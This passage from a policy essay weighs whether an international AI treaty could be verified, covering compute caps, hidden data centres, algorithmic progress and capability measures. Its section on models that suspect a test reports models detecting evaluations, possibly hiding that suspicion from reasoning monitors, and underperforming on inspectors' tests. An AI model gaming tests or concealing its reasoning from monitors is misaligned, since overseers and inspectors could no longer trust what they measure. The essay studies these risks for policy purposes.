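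| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |
| 500,000 | 1.4 hours | 14 hours | 2 months |

Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, an illegal run could take only three days, so inspectors could not hope to catch it under way and would have to find the chips before it began. A cap of 10^27 would give them years to find a site of 10,000 chips, but only two months if the cheater had 500,000. The range of MIRI's guess therefore includes both a regime that works and one that has almost no time to respond.

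A developer that exceeds a cap may still be far from building a dangerous system, though. Rahman reports Epoch AI's estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and 6.6 × 10^25 to train GPT-5. Ten thousand hidden chips would need about two months to match the GPT-4 figure and a little over six months to match the GPT-5 figure. They would pass MIRI's cap after three days, having done about a twentieth of the computing that went into GPT-4. A low cap is easy to break, but it leaves a cheater with more computing still to do before reaching a dangerous system, at least until better methods reduce the amount needed.

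These times are also optimistic for the cheater, since they hold only if the chips run without interruption at one well-connected site and the first attempt succeeds. A long run gives other states more chances to find it. For illustration, if a hidden site had a 5% chance of discovery each month, the chance would be about 40% over ten months and more than 99% over eight years. A cheater could finish sooner by using more chips, but then the site would be larger and use more power, and more people would know about the project.

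### Underwater sites and scattered ones

Some analysts worry that a state could put a data centre where satellites cannot see it. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, examined whether a state could train a model in a seabed data centre with computing power equal to 100,000 H100 chips. They found that such a site would be hard to detect once running. Satellites probably could not pick up its heat in most open coastal waters, and underwater microphones would have trouble distinguishing it from other marine equipment.

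Building a secret underwater data centre would be conspicuous. Only about 14 to 17 countries can make full-size submarines, which need similar pressure hulls, and only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables. Other states could watch the shipyards and track the ships. The site would also be hard to maintain. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and engineers have to fix many such faults by hand. The secret site would need 150 to 200 megawatts, whereas a partly submerged data centre off Shanghai was running at 2.3 megawatts in May 2026.

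Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state that cares more about secrecy than cost could build an underwater site. They think this is unlikely, mainly because a cheater would find it much easier to use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building.

A state might also divide a training run among many sites, each too small to attract attention. Developers normally put their chips in one place because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but researchers have found ways to train with much less communication. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if these methods keep improving, within a decade outsiders could be unable to detect frontier training by physical means.

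Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, modelled such training and concluded that technical detection alone would not be enough to stop it. Rahman thinks that combining chip registers, whistleblower programmes, inspections and ordinary intelligence work would make the rules enforceable again. The model extrapolates far beyond the largest published run of this kind, which used about a hundredth of the compute that Rahman expects to be feasible, so nobody knows how well the training methods would work at that scale.

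Spreading out a training run wastes some computing power, so a cheater needs more chips in total, which are harder to keep off a register. It also involves more people. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that a secret network would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and argues that a state could never be sure that all of them would keep quiet. After Rahman's research, MIRI also widened the definition of the clusters that its draft treaty would require owners to register. MIRI now considers such a network highly unlikely to stay secret. But its confidence depends partly on the parties locating a very large share of existing chips when the treaty starts, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that task to fail first.

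### Combining imperfect methods

Baker and colleagues, most of whom work at the RAND think tank, don't expect any one method to be enough. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could eventually provide separate evidence of cheating:

- security features inside AI chips
- devices that record the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power chips use
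- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

They treat satellite images only as a supplement. The first three layers need much more research before states could rely on them, while the last three could start fairly soon.

When several layers guard against the same kind of cheating, a cheater has to get past all of them. But a cheater can choose which kind of cheating to attempt. If inspectors had a 95% chance of catching the misuse of known chips and a 50% chance of finding a hidden site, a sensible cheater would hide a site and face only the 50% chance. Baker and colleagues conclude that a regime's chance of catching a cheater is about the same as that of its weakest part.

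This partly explains why experts can sound more optimistic than Koopmanschap and Barten without contradicting them. Harack and colleagues think that states cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after a few years of serious effort, even if scattered training works well and methods improve quickly. Their main designs involve installing equipment in data centres that inspectors can enter. For undeclared sites, they rely more on intelligence and on accounting for the supply of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals they compared also focus more on known chips than on finding hidden ones.

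To find a hidden site, inspectors would have to combine clues that prove little separately. A manufacturer's records might show a large order of electrical equipment that no declared data centre received. Power data might then narrow the search to a few buildings, and someone who had worked in one of them might say what was inside. Harack and colleagues multiply the chances of getting past each method, provided the methods are independent. A cheater with a 20% chance of getting past one method and a 5% chance of getting past another would have a 1% chance of getting past both (0.20 × 0.05).

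If the methods are not independent, the true chance of failure could be anywhere from zero to 5%. It would be 5% if everything that defeated the stronger method also defeated the weaker one. A government might control both the utility that reports power use and the company that bought the equipment, and falsify both sets of records. It could also staff the site with people it trusted to keep quiet. Inspectors who multiplied the separate chances of failure would then be far too confident.

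The dependence between detection methods can also work against the cheater, because the effort to defeat one can make another more likely to succeed. Baker and colleagues point out that a state that hid a data centre from satellites by putting it underwater might have to hire one of the few companies experienced in such work, whose employees could report it. Forging records also requires people who could report the forgery.

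However, most of the technical layers help little with chips that a state hid before signing. Inspectors cannot attach sensors to chips they haven't found, and they cannot trust security features that the owner has had years to study. That leaves whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, which all depend at least partly on someone talking or leaking. A state with good counterintelligence could weaken all three. The Soviet Union kept the scale of its large biological weapons programme secret for about 17 years. Rewards and protection for whistleblowers might have exposed it sooner, but the case still seems to weaken MIRI's argument that a big secret cannot last.

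The number of people who know about a covert training project may also fall. The papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors, and those lists probably omit many people who built and maintained the data centres. As AI systems take over more of the research, a covert project will need fewer scientists. It would still need electricians and maintenance workers, but they might not know what the chips were being used for.

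## How spreading know-how weakens a limit on hardware

Even if inspectors found every large hidden site, algorithmic progress would weaken a limit on hardware over time. A better network design gets more out of each operation, and cleaner data can teach the same skill with fewer examples. Researchers describe the trend with a halving time, h, in which the compute needed for a given capability falls by half. After time t,

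compute needed = starting amount × 2^(−t/h)

Ho's 2024 study, *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, it would halve six times in four years, so a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take one sixty-fourth as much, or about 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need over nine months for the training run today, but less than five days four years from now.

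A state might not even have to cheat, because under a cap of 10^25 FLOP it could lawfully reach that capability after about 27 months. To prevent this, the parties would have to lower the cap by almost two-thirds every year, and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller sites. MIRI's draft treaty appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). In that paper, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and they don't know whether anyone could monitor them.

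### How fast the requirement is falling

The eight-month figure comes from models released between 2012 and 2023 and covers only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Most later estimates show faster improvement. *The Price of Progress* (2025) is an exception, finding a threefold improvement each year based on the falling price of using open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. This price reflects the cost of running models rather than training them, so the agreement with the older figure may be partly a coincidence.

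MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 to estimate how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of capability fell. For each level, its author, Aaron Scher, fitted a trend line to the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and about 60-fold on a weighted average. Scher expected a fall of roughly 20-fold in the following year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. In the discussion of the paper, he considered whether a few inefficiently trained models had inflated the result, and replied that levels without those models still showed declines of 16-fold or more.

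In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviewed the existing estimates and settled on a tenfold fall each year in the compute needed to reach a given capability, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy", mainly because companies rarely disclose how much compute they use. Extrapolating from the few known cases can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. If that happened every month, the requirement would fall more than 200-million-fold in a year.

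At the slow end, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms improved 2.1-fold a year up to 2023.

| Estimate | Fall per year | Halving time | What 10^26 FLOP becomes after four years | Time until it falls below 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1-fold | 11 months | 5 × 10^24 | 6.2 years |
| Ho (2024 study) | 2.8-fold | 8 months | 1.6 × 10^24 | 4.4 years |
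| Epoch AI's best guess | 10-fold | 3.6 months | 10^22 | 2 years |
| MIRI's expectation | 20-fold | 2.8 months | 6 × 10^20 | 1.5 years |

The faster estimates may not apply to most limits. Scher measured "catch-up" progress, the decline in the compute developers need to reach a level that somebody has already reached, often with the help of the earlier model. Most limits are meant to prevent capabilities that nobody has yet, and a cheater pursuing one of those would have no earlier model to learn from.

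Still, evidence from 2026 points towards the faster estimates. In September, the small AI company Magic matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, according to Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026). The run cost about $0.5 million and used roughly half as much compute as pretraining GPT-3, which is well below MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24 FLOP.

OpenAI's own models have also improved faster. Their pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026). This doesn't directly give a new halving time, because loss also falls when a developer uses more compute. The blogger gw suggests in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had trouble scaling up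 pretraining for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the pace may not last, but the episode would show that improvements can accumulate unseen and then take effect in a single model.

That could also happen under a limit. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that laboratories held back by a limit on pretraining could use the time to find better training methods. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, the later training on scored tasks. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on an index of capabilities, compared with 127 for GPT-4o. MIRI's draft separately caps training after pretraining at 10^23 FLOP.

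### Whether progress depends on large experiments

If better methods only worked in large training runs, a limit on hardware would also slow the improvements in methods that weaken it. Gundlach and colleagues found some evidence for this. They trained small models with old and new methods and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. The largest gain came from replacing an older type of network, the LSTM, with the Transformer. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

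Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023, and estimated that methods had become 3,360 times more efficient since 2012. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain came from two changes that work better at larger scales. They estimated that the total gain at small scales was less than 100-fold. They conclude that restrictions on compute might slow algorithmic progress substantially, partly because a valuable method can look unimpressive in a small test.

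This is less reassuring for a treaty than it sounds, because a cap of 10^24 FLOP is almost 80 times the budget at which the study estimated the 3,360-fold gain. A cheater who stayed below the cap could still use those improvements. The study also extrapolated across several orders of magnitude from tiny experiments and left out reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering. Epoch AI adds that models had recently improved without much growth in training compute, which better data probably explains more easily than scale does.

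Inventing a method has often taken little hardware. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide, and about half with less than eight. Researchers developed the Transformer, the innovation that gains most from scale, on a single machine with eight older chips. A hardware limit would therefore interfere more with using such a discovery at scale than with making it.

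Barnett, who also works at MIRI, acknowledges that these figures understate the compute researchers actually used. The figures come from published papers, which usually omit failed experiments, often omit later tests at larger scale, and don't cover secret work at closed companies. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, even though they can copy ideas from others.

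The amount of hardware a typical innovation needs is also growing. If the trend continues, it will reach about 1,000 H100s in 2028. A cap could then slow research done openly, but a state with 10,000 hidden chips would have more than enough for a typical innovation.

### Restricting the research itself

MIRI concluded that limiting hardware would not be enough, so its draft agreement would also ban research that makes AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, or that undermines verification. Scher and colleagues worry about sudden jumps in training efficiency as well as steady progress. They cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute requirement 7.2-fold, equivalent to about two years of normal progress. A comparable discovery could make a hardware cap obsolete with little warning.

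Inspectors would have to monitor people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. They propose interviews and whistleblower programmes to check what those people are working on. A member of MIRI's technical governance team guesses that a few hundred matter most, and that if the top 500 stopped, progress in methods would slow to about a third of its current rate. The compute needed to reach a given capability would then halve every 24 months instead of every eight, so matching a 10^26 FLOP training run would still take 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP after four years.

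MIRI also suggests placing auditors inside companies that used to do frontier research. OpenAI, for example, could keep turning existing models into products while American and Chinese auditors checked that it was not developing better ones. American nuclear power plants already have resident government inspectors.

Another proposal is a list of approved techniques. Anyone training a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would have to show inspectors the code, and a method missing from the list would be evidence of banned research. The rule would make it hard to use monitored chips to test a new idea at large scale, where Gundlach and colleagues think much of the idea's value would appear.

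MIRI's researchers admit that these ideas are unfinished. They have no workable definition of the research they want to ban and no settled way to verify the ban. The list would not cover hidden chips or small experiments, and the figure of 500 people is only a gut estimate. That estimate also assumes that humans do most of the research, but AI systems now do a growing share. Copies of an AI researcher on hidden chips would be much harder for inspectors to track than 500 people. Koopmanschap and Barten did not study how much a research ban would slow the fall in compute requirements.

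### How a cheater could get methods from others

A cheater doesn't have to invent everything itself. Researchers publish many of their methods, and rivals can learn from a successful product what is possible even when its developer keeps the details secret. Epoch AI notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several laboratories built reasoning models of their own within months.

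Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, point out that employees constantly change jobs, taking their knowledge with them, and discuss breakthroughs on company messaging systems. A government could also bribe or coerce an insider, or hack a company to steal its research and finished models. Choussat and Khoja argue that a state racing ahead would soon lose its secrets in these ways, bringing its rival to "algorithmic parity".

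Open-weight models save a cheater even more work, because anyone can download the finished weights. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models lagged the best closed models by an average of four months. The lag in hacking and other cyber capabilities was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. A treaty could stop new releases but could not recall existing copies, and a cheater could start covert training from those.

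Even when a company keeps its model's weights private, a rival can collect the model's answers and train its own model on them, which developers loosely call distillation. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with its Claude models. Epoch AI's Ho thinks distillation can allow a developer to reach roughly the same broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less.

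The savings shrink if the new model is too small. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of graduate-level science questions. A distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 62.1%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. A company can also block distillation by keeping its best model to itself.

### When the compliant party can catch up

The easy spread of know-how is also a problem for the objection, which depends on a cheater's lead becoming decisive. If the cheater can easily learn from others, they may also be able to learn from it, which would shrink its lead.

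Better methods also help whoever has more hardware. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an access effect, which lets more developers reach a given capability, from a performance effect, which lets every developer do more with the compute it has. The largest investors in compute therefore tend to reach new capabilities first. If two sides learn the same method and benefit equally from it, a side with ten times the other's compute keeps that advantage.

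Suppose the cheater's methods are L months ahead. It then gets 2^(L/h) times as much from each chip. If the compliant party has R times as many chips, it can still train the stronger system as long as

L < h × log₂R

| Halving time | Longest tolerable lag if R = 10 | Longest tolerable lag if R = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 months | 53 months |
| 3.6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 month | 3 months | 7 months |

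The last row is a hypothetical case in which AI systems speed up the cheater's research. In every row, the compliant party also needs time to discover the breach, switch its chips from permitted work and train a new model. Ho uses three months as an example of how long the training alone might take, and the cheater would keep improving in the meantime.

The compliant party is therefore well placed if the cheater's laboratories leak know-how and the cheater's hidden chips are far fewer than its own. Leads in AI have often been short under such conditions. In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was six to 12 months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled leading American ones on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

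This protects the United States better than China. The United States has roughly ten times as much compute, so if it hid a tenth of its chips, the hidden project would have about as many chips as China has in total. R would be about 1, so China would have no hardware advantage to make up for worse methods.

The compliant party is much worse off if the cheater runs a closed project. Most of the evidence on copying concerns products that companies released publicly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory deploys an impressive model, and others identify the advances behind it and copy them. A covert project would publish no papers and offer no model for others to query. If AI did most of the research, the project would also have few employees to hire away or bribe. The cheater could still read its rivals' papers and use their models.

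Hacking would still be possible, as Choussat and Khoja argue, but they describe companies with ordinary internal networks. A state that planned to cheat could isolate its project more carefully. The compliant party would also have to suspect that the project existed before it could try to hack it.

A ban on research would slow the spread of better methods, but it could also widen the gap between a cheater and a party that obeyed the ban, which would stop developing its own methods and might not recognise how far the cheater could get. MIRI's team has considered a closely supervised "shadow" project that would try to find out what a cheater could achieve, using only as many chips as a cheater might have hidden. One member of the team is unsure whether this is wise, since the project might itself create the system the treaty is meant to prevent.

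## Why outsiders struggle to observe what software can do

A government could know where all of a rival's chips are and still not know what the rival's AI systems can do. Dodge and Hochberg treat this as a reason to give up on arms control for AI, because one model can do both harmless and harmful work. But almost everything states have agreed to limit has some civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, give the examples of nuclear reactors, rockets, aircraft and ships, and ask why the overlap between civilian and military uses defeats some agreements and not others.

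Two properties of a technology affect how hard it is to limit by agreement. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. Integration is how deeply it is embedded in the armed forces and the ordinary economy. If the uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely to find a breach, and if the technology is deeply embedded, a close look exposes many secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments can often accept one of these problems, but arms control is hardest when a technology has both.

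| Technology | Do military and civilian uses look different? | Is it part of ordinary industry? |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles | Mostly, though space rockets are similar | Hardly |
| Biotechnology | Often not until someone fills a weapon | Yes, in medicine, farming and food |
| AI | No, the same model can serve both | Yes, and increasingly |

A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, which helped Soviet weapons plants pass as civilian ones. A biological weapons programme still eventually needs bombs or sprayers, but an AI system can switch from civilian to military work when a user types a different instruction.

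Most proposed AI limits avoid part of this problem because they don't ask inspectors to separate military from civilian uses. A cap on training applies to a medical model as much as to a military one. The INF Treaty similarly covered missiles with nuclear and conventional warheads alike, so inspectors did not have to check which kind a missile had. But under such limits, the parties give up harmless uses along with dangerous ones. Inspectors would still have to distinguish chips being used for forbidden training from chips serving customers.

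### What inspectors can count

Chips, buildings and power lines are each in one place at a time. When a state destroys a missile in front of inspectors, it has one missile fewer, but destroying a copy of a model's weights proves much less because the inspectors cannot know how many other copies there are. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte and fits on a portable drive.

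Inspectors could identify a model that a state had shown them. A standard program can turn the file of weights into a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight. Inspectors could compare codes to confirm that the model running in a data centre is the one they tested, but they would learn nothing about a model the state had hidden. Skills are even harder to count, since an engineer who has learned to train a powerful system keeps that knowledge after the agreement takes effect.

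Counting a state's hardware gives a loose upper limit on what it could build, because the same chips can produce very different systems. Inspectors need some other measure to judge how capable a particular system is.

### Training compute and computing at the time of use

Training compute becomes a less accurate guide to capability as methods improve. A training threshold also leaves out the computing a system uses after training. Reasoning models usually do better when they can work on a problem for longer. On the AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers use as a test, giving a model 100 times as much computing per question has typically raised its score from about 20% to 80%.

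A state could therefore train a model lawfully, then use hidden chips to get better answers from it by using more computing on each question. At 100 times the computing per question, the same chips can answer only a hundredth as many questions, so this would make more sense for a few valuable problems, such as finding a better training method, than for everyday work.

### Test scores

Inspectors could instead test the system itself. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed safety commitments that depend on whether their models reach certain thresholds. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, noted that such rules need accurate evaluations and warned that evaluations were not on track to meet that need.

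One reason is that models become too capable for the tests to measure. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing earns 25%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. Around 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so even a model that answers correctly can hardly score above 93%. Two models near that ceiling may differ greatly in ability but get similar scores.

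This matters more for a treaty than for a customer choosing between products, because a customer wants to know what a model can do, whereas an inspector has to show what it cannot do. The best evidence is failure on a hard test, and such tests are getting scarce. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that companies justify releasing their models partly by citing upper limits on the risk, and suggests testing models on unsolved problems. Failure on an unsolved problem would be weak evidence, though, because nobody knows in advance how hard the problem is.

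A model may also fail a test because the tester put in too little effort. Testers use the term "elicitation" for the work of getting the best out of a model, which includes writing better prompts, supplying tools, and building software that lets the model plan and check its work. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) predicted that at the start of 2026, ordinary agents with low elicitation would solve 54% of a set of real software problems, and the best agents with high elicitation would solve 87%. Foreign inspectors with a few weeks of access would probably get results closer to the lower figure, while a government that wanted to use the model would have years to reach the higher one.

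### Models that suspect a test

Test results are also less informative if a model detects the test and gives the answers evaluators expect, rather than acting as it would in daily use. OpenAI has said that its newer models can often detect tests, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models before their release, found that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports this figure and concludes that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Monitors often rely on the text in which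 a model reasons about its next action. If a model stopped writing down its suspicion that it was being tested, testers would find that suspicion harder to detect.

A tester who sees good behaviour or a low score can no longer assume that the model would behave or score the same way outside the test. However, the 96% figure does not show that the model behaved better because it suspected a test. The figure also concerns tests of behaviour, and a model might recognise a test of ability and still do its best.

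A government could train a model to fail whatever looked like an inspection. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution until they were over. Inspectors could make their tests more realistic, since odd data or unconvincing replies from a tool can reveal a test. They could also train the model briefly on the task it had failed, to see whether a hidden ability appeared. That would require access to the weights, which a government may consider too valuable to share.

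Inspectors also need to know that a model exists. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the chart of its progress OpenAI published in November 2026 included an internal model some way ahead of GPT-6.2, its best public one. Rivals learned of that lead because OpenAI chose to reveal it. A state that relied on a rival's public products would always be looking at older systems, and a covert project would have no public products.

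### The search for a shared yardstick

OpenAI published that record as part of a proposal. On 22 November its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The text comes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, the tester records the probability, p, that the model had given to the token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

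loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, the same as for predicting a fair coin toss. Lower values mean better prediction.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main evaluation data and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the model at 0.76. An inspector could not have predicted new mathematics from that ten-point rise.

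Perplexity has an advantage over training compute. If a developer finds a method that trains a better predictor on the same chips, perplexity falls but the compute figure stays the same. Pachocki suggested that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only once people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, turned this into a broader proposal. Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. In *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, Constantin (2026) points out that Altman and Brockman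 did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. The last two omissions matter most to anyone worried about cheating.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but described three drawbacks of basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers them in detail.

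The most serious flaw in loss as a measure of capability is that it does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on an index of capabilities, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart, so a limit set slightly below GPT-4's loss would have allowed most of the progress of those years. Extra reasoning when a model is used does not lower its measured loss either.

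Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the crude example of a very capable model built never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to any Z in the test data, and because −ln 0 is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite too. An auditor would notice that trick. But if a company changed how it splits text into tokens, or trained the model to predict several tokens at once, it could be unclear whether the company was cheating or doing research.

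The third drawback is that such a limit would encourage a shift towards reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this kind of training may be more likely to make AI behave in ways people did not intend, and Anthropic has some evidence that flawed training tasks contributed to recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures cover more of what matters, but the first two depend on tests, which can fail to bring out everything a model can do, and a model may behave differently when it detects signs of testing.

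Pachocki had already acknowledged that perplexity misses progress outside pretraining and is hard to compare across laboratories. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make the comparison fairly easily with a shared set of test data. They favour a limit on perplexity despite its faults, as a standard that laboratories could improve over time. They would like it more if it also restricted research on better training methods, because a company that broke the limit would then have fewer unused improvements to adopt.

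Perplexity is little help to a government trying to detect cheating from a distance. Measuring it requires running the raw model on test data and recording the probabilities it assigns, which can't be done without the developer's cooperation or a stolen copy. Perplexity could make an agreement more precise when the parties are open about their models, but it could not reveal a model that one of them was hiding.

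### Limiting inputs or conduct instead

Negotiators can avoid measuring capability by limiting something visible. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of launchers for long-range missiles, largely because satellites could count silos. Satellites could not show how many warheads each missile carried, and the agreement did not limit warheads. Both countries kept fitting several warheads to each missile, so their arsenals grew within the agreed number of launchers.

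A limit on chips or training compute would have a similar gap, because it would miss gains from better methods, stolen weights and longer reasoning at the time of use. It would still be useful if it forced a cheating state to find tens of thousands of chips first, since that could slow the state down even if nobody could measure the resulting model's capabilities.

SALT II dealt with missiles that looked alike by counting every missile of a type as carrying several warheads if a country had tested that type with several. An AI agreement could likewise count any large group of chips as training a forbidden system unless its owner showed otherwise. This would make it harder to hide a training run among ordinary work, but it would burden every hospital, bank and university that used such chips, and the burden would grow as AI became more deeply integrated into the economy.

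Governments could also limit what they do with AI rather than what they have. The agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should take part in military decisions is one such limit. States could add promises not to use AI against each other's power grids or nuclear command systems. Other governments would sometimes notice a breach, because a cyberattack has victims, but they might struggle to prove who was responsible. They would be much less likely to notice if an army removed the step in its software that waits for an officer's approval.

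Rules about conduct are least useful against the main danger raised in the objection. A state could follow them all while secretly developing a decisive capability, and break them only when it was ready to use it. The rules might still prevent accidents and some attacks in the meantime.

### When an honest state looks like a cheater

Outsiders who cannot tell what a system can do may also suspect a state that is keeping its word. Rapid algorithmic progress makes this more likely, because a surprisingly capable model could come from either a better method or a hidden data centre. DeepSeek reported training the model behind R1 on 2,048 chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with American export rules. In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told CNBC that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which those rules barred it from buying. Outsiders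 could not settle the matter. Under a treaty, a similar dispute could lead one government to accuse another of a breach.

A model could also make an honest government look as if it were cheating. Suppose the model did worse than it could on an inspector's test because it detected signs of testing, and its developers were unaware of this. If the inspectors later discovered its real abilities, they might conclude that the government had trained it to deceive them.

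Even a fairly good test would raise many false alarms if most states complied. Suppose one state in ten is cheating, and a test flags 80% of cheaters and 20% of honest states. Out of 100 states, it would flag eight of the ten cheaters and 18 of the 90 honest ones, so more than two-thirds of the flagged states would be honest.

Repeated reviews make the problem worse. If an honest state has a 5% chance of a false alarm at each of four independent reviews a year, it has a 64% chance of at least one within five years. If the other side permanently abandoned the limit after an alarm, the agreement would probably collapse even though no one had broken it.

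The accused state could open more of its laboratories, but it still couldn't prove that it has no other model elsewhere. The accuser could wait for a second, independent sign of cheating before acting. With the same error rate, both signs would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But waiting would delay detection and give a real cheater more time to work.

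## When a state cannot stop its own firms and citizens

A government may sign a limit on AI development and intend to keep it, but a company, a smuggler or an AI system on its territory may still break it. In an article on diplomacy and domestic politics, Putnam (1988) called this "involuntary defection". He pictured a negotiator at two tables, one with foreign governments and one with the domestic groups whose cooperation the deal requires. Those groups have to "ratify" the deal, by which he meant any step needed to carry it out, not only a vote in parliament. If a government sincerely promises the International Monetary Fund that it will cut spending, but its trade unions refuse to cooperate, ratification has failed.

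A state could breach an AI limit involuntarily even after its parliament had passed every law the agreement required, because a firm might break those laws in secret.

Putnam thought the fear of involuntary defection could be as fatal to cooperation as the fear of deliberate cheating. In the mid-1980s, West German officials hesitated to coordinate economic policy with Washington because they doubted that the Reagan administration was politically able to cut the budget deficit. A state worried about AI has similar reason for concern even if its rival is sincere. A forbidden system built by a private firm in the rival state could be as dangerous as one built by the rival government, since that government could seize it.

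The two kinds of breach need different remedies, though. A threat to resume racing can deter a government that is deciding whether to cheat. It can also make an honest government police its firms harder, but no threat can give that government control it lacks. An honest government will, however, help inspectors find the culprit.

### Weak states and shallow treaties

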